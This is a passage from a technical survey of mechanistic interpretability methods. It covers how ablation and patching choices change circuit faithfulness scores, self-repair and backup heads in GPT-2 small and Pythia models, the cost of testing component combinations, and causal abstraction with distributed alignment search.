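Researchers also have to decide how far a replacement should spread. Patching a node changes a component's output for everything that comes after it. Patching an edge changes the output that one later component receives and leaves the original value in place for the rest of the model. Patching a path changes a whole chain of connections from input to output. Many papers, including the one on indirect objects by Wang and colleagues, use "path patching" for what this section calls edge patching.

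In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component A might affect the output only through component B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Patching A and B as nodes can give the same results in both cases. Patching only the direct connection from A to the output distinguishes them, because it has an effect only in the second case.

Paths would be the most precise choice, but there are too many of them. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or not. That gives 26 options per layer and about 95 quadrillion paths (26¹²), before counting token positions.

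A circuit made of edges can look much more accurate when researchers test it as a set of nodes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how models from the open Pythia family copy a word from an earlier sequence. In one test, they kept only the edges their search had selected. In the other, they kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, and the circuits' accuracy was as much as 85 percentage points higher. Much of the accuracy in that second test came from edges that were not part of the proposed explanation.

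### One circuit, many scores

Zhang and Nanda had already compared some of these options. Miller and colleagues studied a larger set and identified six decisions behind any ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model; whether to patch nodes, edges or paths; what replacement value to use; which token positions to change; whether to use noising or denoising; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of the seven well-known papers they examined had made the same six choices.

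Miller and colleagues' main case study was the 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87% for it, replacing nodes outside the circuit with averages and treating each head as part of the circuit only at certain token positions. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways. Scores were lower when they used values from individual prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position instead of only those that the circuit leaves out. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning that it favoured the wrong name.

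Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. When the replacements were also specific to token positions, the median was well over 100%. This is a particular problem because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at specific positions, so this version of the test matches their hypothesis best. In the Pythia models, by contrast, the edge-level test gave much lower scores. Edge ablation cuts connections between the circuit's own heads that node ablation leaves intact. In GPT-2 small, some of these connections presumably suppress the right answer.

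Even apparently minor details changed the result. The score was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and it rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more prompts to compute the averages.

### Dividing before or after averaging

The order of averaging and dividing also affects the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all prompts, for the circuit and for the full model, and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. They could just as naturally have calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%.

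Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided before averaging. The scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit reproduces the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that most of the extreme scores are harmless. They measured how far a circuit's score was from perfect, both as a ratio and as a plain difference. The worst ratios came from prompts on which the full model barely preferred one answer to the other, as in the second prompt above. The plain differences tended to be larger on prompts where the model had a strong preference. A score of 500% therefore often means that the denominator was close to zero, not that the circuit behaved very differently from the model.

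Small denominators can't explain everything, though. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) avoided ratios by checking whether the 26-head circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong.

| Replacement outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Same name when the model is right | Same name when the model is wrong |
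|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Value from another prompt | 64.4% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Li and Janson's constant | 90.6% | about 100% | 10.0% |

(The faithfulness column subtracts the score of a model with everything ablated, so it isn't directly comparable with the published 87%.)

Under mean ablation, the circuit gives the right answer on most of the prompts that the model gets wrong, so it explains the model's errors poorly. This hardly affects the average, because GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of these prompts wrong. The circuit still agreed with the model less often on errors than on correct answers when Zhang and colleagues compared cases in which the model was equally undecided. They then searched for heads left out of the circuit that would reproduce the errors if added back. Adding heads back at 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from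 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point.

The closer match to the model's errors in the second row of the table may not be a real improvement. There are only two names to choose from, so whenever the circuit gives the wrong name on a prompt that the model also got wrong, it matches the model. Using values from other prompts made the circuit wrong more often on both the prompts that the model got wrong and those it got right, including nearly 9% of the latter.

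### When a different replacement asks for a different circuit

It is hard to know whether one of these scores is correct for a trained model, so Miller and colleagues used a compiled transformer, whose algorithm is known. The model, called X-Proportion, takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

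An attention head in the second layer calculates the fraction. It gets the information about which letters are x's from an MLP in the first layer. It also has an edge straight from the input, but it uses only the position of each letter from this edge, which it needs to identify which letters came earlier.

Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the replacement. Suppose a researcher replaces the edge's value with its value from the string "z, w, w, y, x". The letters change, but the third letter is still in third place, so the head receives the same positions and the output doesn't change. Under this test, the edge is unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, which the head needs, so by this test the edge is essential. Mean ablation can give either result, because averaging separately at each position preserves the positional information, while averaging over all positions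 destroys it.

Both circuits are correct, but confusing them causes mistakes. The zero-ablation circuit contains everything the model needs to compute its output, while the circuit found with replacements from other prompts contains everything that makes the output differ between strings of the same length. An earlier paper tested three automatic search methods on this model, using replacements from other prompts to find circuits but counting the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, so all three methods appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on edges and compared the results with the correct circuit for that kind of replacement. All three methods then recovered it perfectly.

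The same choice arises in the indirect object identification task. Miller and colleagues suggest using zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all, and mean ablation to study only how it selects which name. "The effect of ablating this head" is as ambiguous as "the effect of changing the patient's gender" until the researcher specifies how the change is made.

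### Different questions or bad estimates

Two methods can therefore disagree because they estimate different quantities, as in X-Proportion, where no amount of extra data would make them agree. They can also disagree when they estimate the same quantity but one or both do so badly, in which case more prompts or more exact calculations should reduce the disagreement.

Some disagreement between published circuits is clearly due to bad estimates. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a search on a single indirect object prompt that returned a circuit which failed on that same prompt, while circuits found on paraphrases of it succeeded. A difference in mechanism between prompts can't explain why a circuit fails on the prompt it was found on, so the search must have picked the wrong edges. Automatic searches usually rely on attribution patching or similar approximations, which can produce very different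 circuits for the same task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two of these methods using the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, partly because it kept selecting the same MLPs whatever the task.

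Méloux and colleagues tried to separate the sources of instability. They first calculated the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly. An edge's effect varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the average effect. This variation came from the model and the prompts. When they used a fast approximation instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation had added noise.

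They then drew new samples from the same prompts, with repeats allowed, and reran the whole search each time. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits had an average index of 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a much higher average of 0.80, but that average leaves out one of the three tasks, so the comparison may not be fair.

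Some of their most striking results are weaker than they look. In one Llama model, changing two settings of the search reduced the index to 0.086. But the two circuits had 28 and 10 edges, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. On indirect objects, the same model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits reproduce the model's behavior so poorly, their instability is weak evidence that circuits that work would also be unstable.

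### Does a circuit carry over to other prompts?

Estimation error doesn't seem to be the only reason circuits change with the prompts. Wu and colleagues developed a more accurate approximation. It made circuits from different samples at least as similar as before, and often more similar, but it didn't make circuits from different sentence templates similar. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that there may be no single circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

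Circuits with different edges don't necessarily do different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but those found on rare words worked on common words and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared across most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

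The better test is therefore whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test on 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. One task gave a model a list of items in boxes and asked what one box contained. A circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

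How much of a circuit carries over from one prompt to another also depends on the size of the units. Li and Subramani found that the heads and MLPs that recur in at least half of a task's prompts typically make up 89% of the circuit for any one prompt, compared with 4% for individual neurons. So a model that "uses the same circuit" for different prompts at the level of heads may still use different neurons.

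### What an average over prompts supports

An average supports a claim about the average effect of the chosen intervention over the population the prompts came from. It does not show that the effect is similar on every prompt, or even that the model handles every prompt in the same way. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by searching for one circuit on an equal mix of arithmetic problems and questions about boxes. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, while the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. The combined circuit was mostly the two single-task circuits put together, with 98% of its edges coming from at least one of them.

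Even a large set of prompts often represents a narrow population. Wang and colleagues averaged over 100,000 prompts, but these came from 15 sentence templates filled with different names, places and objects. The effective sample size for a claim about indirect objects in English generally is closer to 15 than to 100,000, because adding names doesn't add sentence structures.

### Error bounds that last while data come in

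Asiaee proposes a way to make such claims precise, called Certified Interventional Fidelity. Before running anything, the researcher states two distributions, one over inputs and one over interventions, and a score Y between 0 and 1. The estimand is the average score over both:

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is a random input and I is a random intervention. The method then gives error bounds for θ that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results, and even if the researcher stops as soon as they look good.

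The simplest version divides the allowed chance of error, δ, among all possible stopping points. After n runs, it uses up δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) and gives a margin of

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n).

The δₙ add up to δ, so the chance that the bounds are ever wrong is at most δ. At 95% confidence and 2,000 runs, the margin is about 0.07, compared with 0.03 for a researcher who had committed to 2,000 runs and looked only once. Another version gives a narrower margin when scores vary little, and it reduced the margin to about 0.005 in tests on the indirect object task.

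Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. They then weight each result by how often the intervention occurs in the stated distribution, divided by how often they chose it, so that the weighted average still estimates the average over the stated distribution.

The bounds don't show whether the researcher chose the right distributions, and that choice can matter far more than sampling error. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits by swapping internal values between images. The simplified network agreed with the original 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are good estimates, but they measure agreement under different rates of swapping.

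The score can also hide problems. For indirect objects, Asiaee measured how much of the right answer returned when circuits of 3 to 13 heads were restored, and counted any result above 100% as 100%. This conceals the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found. And because the model's errors are so rare, a circuit could average 97% recovery and still miss all of them.

All the circuits in this test scored between 0.959 and 0.972. For the smallest, which had three name movers, 110 runs were enough to establish an average above 0.90. But a name mover's clean output already contains the results of the heads that detected the repeated name, so restoring it can bring back the answer without those heads. The score therefore can't show how the model worked out which name to copy, however precisely it is measured.

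## Components that back each other up

Removing a component can leave the output unchanged even if the component was helping to produce it. Another component may have been doing the same job all along, or may have started doing it once the first one stopped. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains the difference with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have broken the bottle, the breakage is overdetermined, because two sufficient causes act at once. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, this is preemption, where a backup produces the effect only if the first cause fails. In both cases, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw.

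Two small networks have the same structure. In both, the input X is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, A₁ copies X, and the output is 1 if either A₁ or A₂ is 1. In the overdetermined network, A₂ also copies X. In the preempted network, A₂ is 1 only if X is 1 and A₁ is 0.

| Intervention | Output if overdetermined | Output if preempted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, set A₁ to 0 | 1 | 1 |
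| Clean run, set A₂ to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run, set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, insert A₁'s clean value | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, insert A₂'s clean value | 1 | 0 |

No single removal changes the output of either network. Mueller recommends inserting activations as well as removing them, and this finds both causes in the overdetermined network. It can't find the backup in the preempted network, because the backup's clean value is 0. To find it, a researcher has to remove A₁ and notice that A₂ rises from 0 to 1. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would at least find A₁ in a case of preemption, but that is true only if the backup is imperfect.

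In practice, backups are usually imperfect. The effects of components with similar functions tend to add up, so removing one usually has a small but detectable effect. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

### When causes do not form a chain

Mueller's second problem is that A can affect B, and B can affect C, while A has no effect on C. In his example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

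The same thing happens in a network where B = A, D = −A and C = B + D. Changing A changes B, and setting B by hand changes C. But changing A leaves C at 0, because D cancels the change in B. McGrath and colleagues use nearly the same equations as a toy model of erasure, in which a later layer cancels an earlier layer's output.

If A affects B and B affects C, then A is guaranteed to affect C when A can set B to every value B can take and every path from A to C goes through B. The second condition almost never holds for a single head or neuron in a transformer, because the residual stream carries information around it. Arrows from A to B and from B to C in a circuit diagram are therefore not evidence that A affects C.

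A search that keeps only components with a clear effect on the output can also miss the steps that explain how the model produced it. An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a list, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, targeting this feature's activation instead of the model's output. In the results, features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The search also returned features for numbered citations, which probably reflected the choice of prompts. Keeping every effect of one component on another would soon make a circuit too large to understand.

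### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's original top answer.

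In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads in GPT-2 small might come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Chinchilla also has backup components but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor redundancy. Testing that idea would require access to the training process, not just the finished weights.

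Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect by ablating single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families. It was incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

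Some of the repair came from rescaling rather than from another component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for perhaps 30% of self-repair. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports similar compensation in a vision model, and finds that it depends on what the removed block computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

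### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair comes from components that were already active in the intact model, not from backups that become active only when something fails. They call these components counterweights because each pushes against another component. When a researcher removes that other component, the counterweight has less to push against, and the output recovers some of what it lost.

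A single ablation can't tell a backup from a counterweight, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step, they measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the correct answer. A backup's contribution should stay flat and then rise once enough of the signal is gone, while a counterweight's should follow a straight line:

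contribution = baseline + γλ, with γ negative.

Of 81 candidates, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the results fairly well at two values in between. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach matched the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

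This is good evidence that much of the compensation is gradual. It is weaker evidence against switches, because the contributions are averages over many prompts, and a backup that switched on at a different value of λ for each prompt could also produce a smooth average slope. The ratio of 52 to 16 is specific to this experiment, because Ahmad and colleagues chose candidates that raise or lower the logits of words for true and false.

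The indirect object circuit probably contains both kinds of compensation. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two negative name movers account for 39% of the self-repair that follows when the name movers are removed. These heads push down whichever name the model is about to output, so they push down less when the name movers are gone. The same paper finds that the backup name movers work differently.

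### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair on indirect object prompts in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and divided the result into parts:

H = D − R − B − N.

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removed, and H is how much the logit difference fell. R is the repair from weaker suppression, B is the repair from all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final rescaling.

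With the same amount of damage (D = 0.5), the smallest model repaired all of it and ended up 0.05 above its original score, while the largest model's score fell by 0.38. One reason is that the largest model had less suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally lowered the score by about 0.2, compared with 1.1 in the smallest model.

The larger models still had backups. In another test on the 12-billion-parameter model, the other heads' direct contributions rose by only 0.07 overall. But when Gupta and colleagues froze the heads that had responded most helpfully, preventing them from adjusting, the loss grew by about 0.30. The overall rise may have been small because some heads helped while others made things worse. The helpful response was also spread across more heads. One head accounted for at least 90% of it in the 1-billion-parameter model, while it took 34 heads to reach that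 share in the 12-billion-parameter model.

The study is too narrow to show that self-repair always fades with size. It covers one main task and one trained model of each size, and even the largest is small by current standards. In the same test, Pythia-6.9B repaired about a third of the damage, far less than the 70% that McGrath and colleagues reported for a model of about the same size. They used a different task and ablated whole layers, and either difference could explain the gap.

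### Removing several components at once

Scores for single components do not determine what happens when a researcher removes several together. Write effect(C) for the fall in the logit difference when a researcher gives every component in a set C its value from the corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

effect(C) = Σ effect(M) + Σ xINT(T),

where the first sum covers every single component M in C and the second covers every subset T with at least two members. Each xINT, or cross-interaction, is the part of the joint effect that the smaller subsets of T don't account for. Two components have one such term, three have four, and the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million.

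Treating each group of components as a single unit makes the formula manageable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads into the 26 in the circuit and the 118 outside it.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

If the two effects added, ablating every head would lower the score by 6.19. It lowers it by only 3.68, so the cross-interaction is about −2.52 (the discrepancy is due to rounding). Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both overall and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts.

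Only attention heads move information between positions in the text. If every head takes its value from a prompt with three unrelated names, nothing about John or Mary reaches the end of the sentence, so the model should have no preference between them on average. When only the circuit's heads take those values, the other 118 still carry information about the original names and push the model towards the wrong one, lowering the score by about 1.1. The same 118 heads raise the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact.

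The cross-interaction between two components is positive if removing either makes the other matter more, as with two causes that can substitute for each other, and negative if removing either makes the other matter less, as with two steps in a sequence. (The sign is reversed for a single component's interaction with the rest of the model, which is negative when the component has a substitute.) In GPT-2 small, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that helps detect the repeated name have negative cross-interactions, which makes sense because the S-inhibition heads depend on that detection.

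### Backups that do not act like backups

Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads in GPT-2 small as backup name movers because they had a noticeable direct effect on the output after the three name movers were disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked whether removing each backup head did more damage when the name movers were already disabled.

| Head | Effect of removing it, name movers intact | Effect of removing it, name movers ablated |
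|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L11H9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| L9H7 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| L10H1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L10H10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L9H0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

L10H2 comes closest to a backup that acts only when needed. L11H2 normally hurts the model's performance but helps when the name movers are removed. The last four heads matter about as much with the name movers as without them. Three of these heads (L10H1, L10H10 and L9H0) are among those that most resemble name movers. Their single-component scores had suggested that something else in the model could replace them, but it doesn't seem to be the name movers.

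As a group, the eight heads do compensate. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they froze the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57. The backups were already active before the ablation and became more active after it, which does not match the simple picture of Billy's rock. The two sets of results are compatible because a head can write more to the output without becoming harder to replace.

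### The cost of checking every combination

A complete search would remove every possible set of components. With 144 heads, there are 10,296 pairs, a manageable number. But if any one of three heads can do a job alone, removing pairs will never reveal this, so the search must also cover the 487,344 sets of three. There are 2¹⁴⁴ subsets in total, or about 2 × 10⁴³. At a billion runs per second, testing them all on a single prompt would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

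*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that several versions of the problem of finding redundant components almost certainly have no fast algorithm. The huge number of possibilities is not enough to show this. A computer can alphabetise a list of 144 names instantly, even though the names can be arranged in far more than 10⁴³ ways.

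One version of the problem is to find a set of at most u neurons whose removal changes a network's output on a single input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and they also rule out several kinds of guaranteed approximation.

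These are worst-case results for multilayer perceptrons. They don't show that any particular trained model is hard to analyse, since training might produce a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't.

Some easier questions are still useful. For example, a researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The network just before the last removal still gives the original output, and it needs the neuron that was removed last. But it may contain many unnecessary neurons and leave out backups. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automatic searches succeed at roughly this task, which would explain why the circuits they find can look convincing without being minimal.

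Testing every combination of components is also feasible when there are few suspected components. For the three name movers and eight labelled backups, this takes only 2,048 runs per prompt.

### What grouping and good guesses save

Ablating half of the heads and discarding that half if nothing changes is not a safe shortcut for the full search, because it can miss heads that back each other up. If two heads can each do a job alone and they fall in different halves, ablating either half changes nothing, and the researcher discards both heads. Ablating a larger group also does not always do more damage, for example in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads.

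Removing a group of heads works better when a hypothesis guides the choice of group. Wang and colleagues had already found that three heads copied the right name to the output, so they removed all three and looked for other heads whose behavior changed. Gong and colleagues generalized this by measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grows after a chosen set is removed. For GPT-2 small, this takes 284 runs per prompt. Each head's change in effect combines all its interactions with the removed set, including those that involve three or more heads.

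When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the method ranked a randomly chosen labelled backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was detecting a response to the name movers in particular. But Wang and colleagues had chosen the labels by removing the same three name movers and looking for a response, which makes good agreement more likely.

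The evidence from other tasks and models is more mixed. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a direct measure of repair, how much worse the model did when they stopped a head from adjusting. The scores and this measure agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads the method chose improved circuits more than adding random heads. It also did better than a stronger alternative, adding more heads of the same type, in five of the eight. The method needs a set of heads to remove, so it can't find a backup for a component nobody has thought to investigate.

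## Different explanations that pass the same intervention tests

Suppose a researcher could remove every possible set of heads from GPT-2 small, with every kind of replacement, on every prompt. More than one algorithm can match the resulting table of interventions and outputs. To conclude that "the model looks for the name that occurs twice", the researcher would still have to propose an algorithm, decide which parts of the network correspond to its variables, and decide what counts as a match.

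### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful description of a complicated one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues want it to separate real explanations of a network from "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with its internal workings. An algorithm H is an abstraction of a network L if intervening on the network has the same effect as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm:

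τ(L(x, i)) = H(τ(x), τ(i))

Here x is an input, i is an intervention, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result, while on the right they translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. The two sides must be equal for every input and every intervention that the translation covers.

Researchers usually test whether a model implements a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions. They patch activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. To predict the patched model's output, they make the same swap in the algorithm, using the variable that supposedly corresponds to those activations. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps for which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

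Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. The task is to output 1 if two inputs are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm copies the first input to V₁ and the second to V₂, then checks whether both are 1. The network computes

H₁ = 0.94 X₁ − 0.34 X₂

H₂ = 0.34 X₁ + 0.94 X₂

and outputs 1 if H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right.

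One test of whether H₁ plays the role of V₁ uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, V₁ changes from 0 to 1, so the output also changes from 0 to 1. In the network, H₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60. The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the output stays at 0 and the match fails. Of the 16 ways to pair a base with a source, this is the only one that fails, so a researcher who tried only a few pairs could easily miss it.

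### Distributed alignment search

The network does have a variable that behaves like V₁, but it is spread over both neurons. Consider two mixtures of them:

Y₁ = 0.94 H₁ + 0.34 H₂

Y₂ = −0.34 H₁ + 0.94 H₂

Apart from rounding, Y₁ equals X₁ and Y₂ equals X₂. Swapping Y₁ instead of H₁ in the failed case gives Y₁ = Y₂ = 1. Converting back to neurons gives H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs 1 as predicted. All 16 pairs now match.

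Going from H to Y is a rotation by 20 degrees. In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one. For a single variable, DAS replaces the base activation vector with

h_new = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_source)

where R is the rotation, P₁ keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable, and P₀ keeps all the others. The researcher adjusts R by gradient descent until the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher still has to choose the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates.

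Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two answers. With a rotation, this algorithm reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, compared with a best result of 73% for groups of individual neurons. Another algorithm also solves the task by storing the identity of the first object and leaving everything else to the last step. Its IIA stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that the test can reject even an algorithm that solves the task.

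A perfect score can still be misleading. In their second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences differ in a single word. A variable recording whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", had an IIA of 100%. But they could also split the same part of the activations into two pieces, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. The model had apparently stored the two words there rather than the relation between them, and presumably compared them later.

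### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations can pass such tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A without B, or B without A".

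Méloux and colleagues compared two strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They tested every sub-network with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, requiring each label to follow from the labels before it. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps under interchange interventions.

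| Strategy | Explanations that passed in one network |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits, with an average of 536 sets of labels each |
| Algorithm first | Both of the algorithms tested, with 159 mappings in total |

A single neuron can have several labels because its activation can take more than two values, while a logic gate's output can take only two. Suppose a neuron computes A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1, so its activation can be 0, 1 or 2. If the researcher treats both 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If only 2 counts as "on", it's an AND gate. Some of these choices conflict with the labels of later neurons, but many do not.

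When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks where they found no explanations. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

The largest counts probably exaggerate the problem. The circuit test doesn't require a circuit to be as small as possible, so a working circuit and the same circuit with one useless connection count as two. The test also checks only what a circuit does when the rest of the network is removed, not whether the full network relies on it. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, because they passed interchange interventions and Méloux and colleagues had removed mappings that were only narrower versions of others. Still, apart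 from noise, XOR has only four inputs, so there are few cases in which a wrong explanation could fail.

Larger networks and richer data may not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then searched its last few layers, which were small enough to search exhaustively. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers do. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

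### When the mapping does the work

DAS only allows rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if τ can use any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a perfect match for any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite pieces of text are.
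- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

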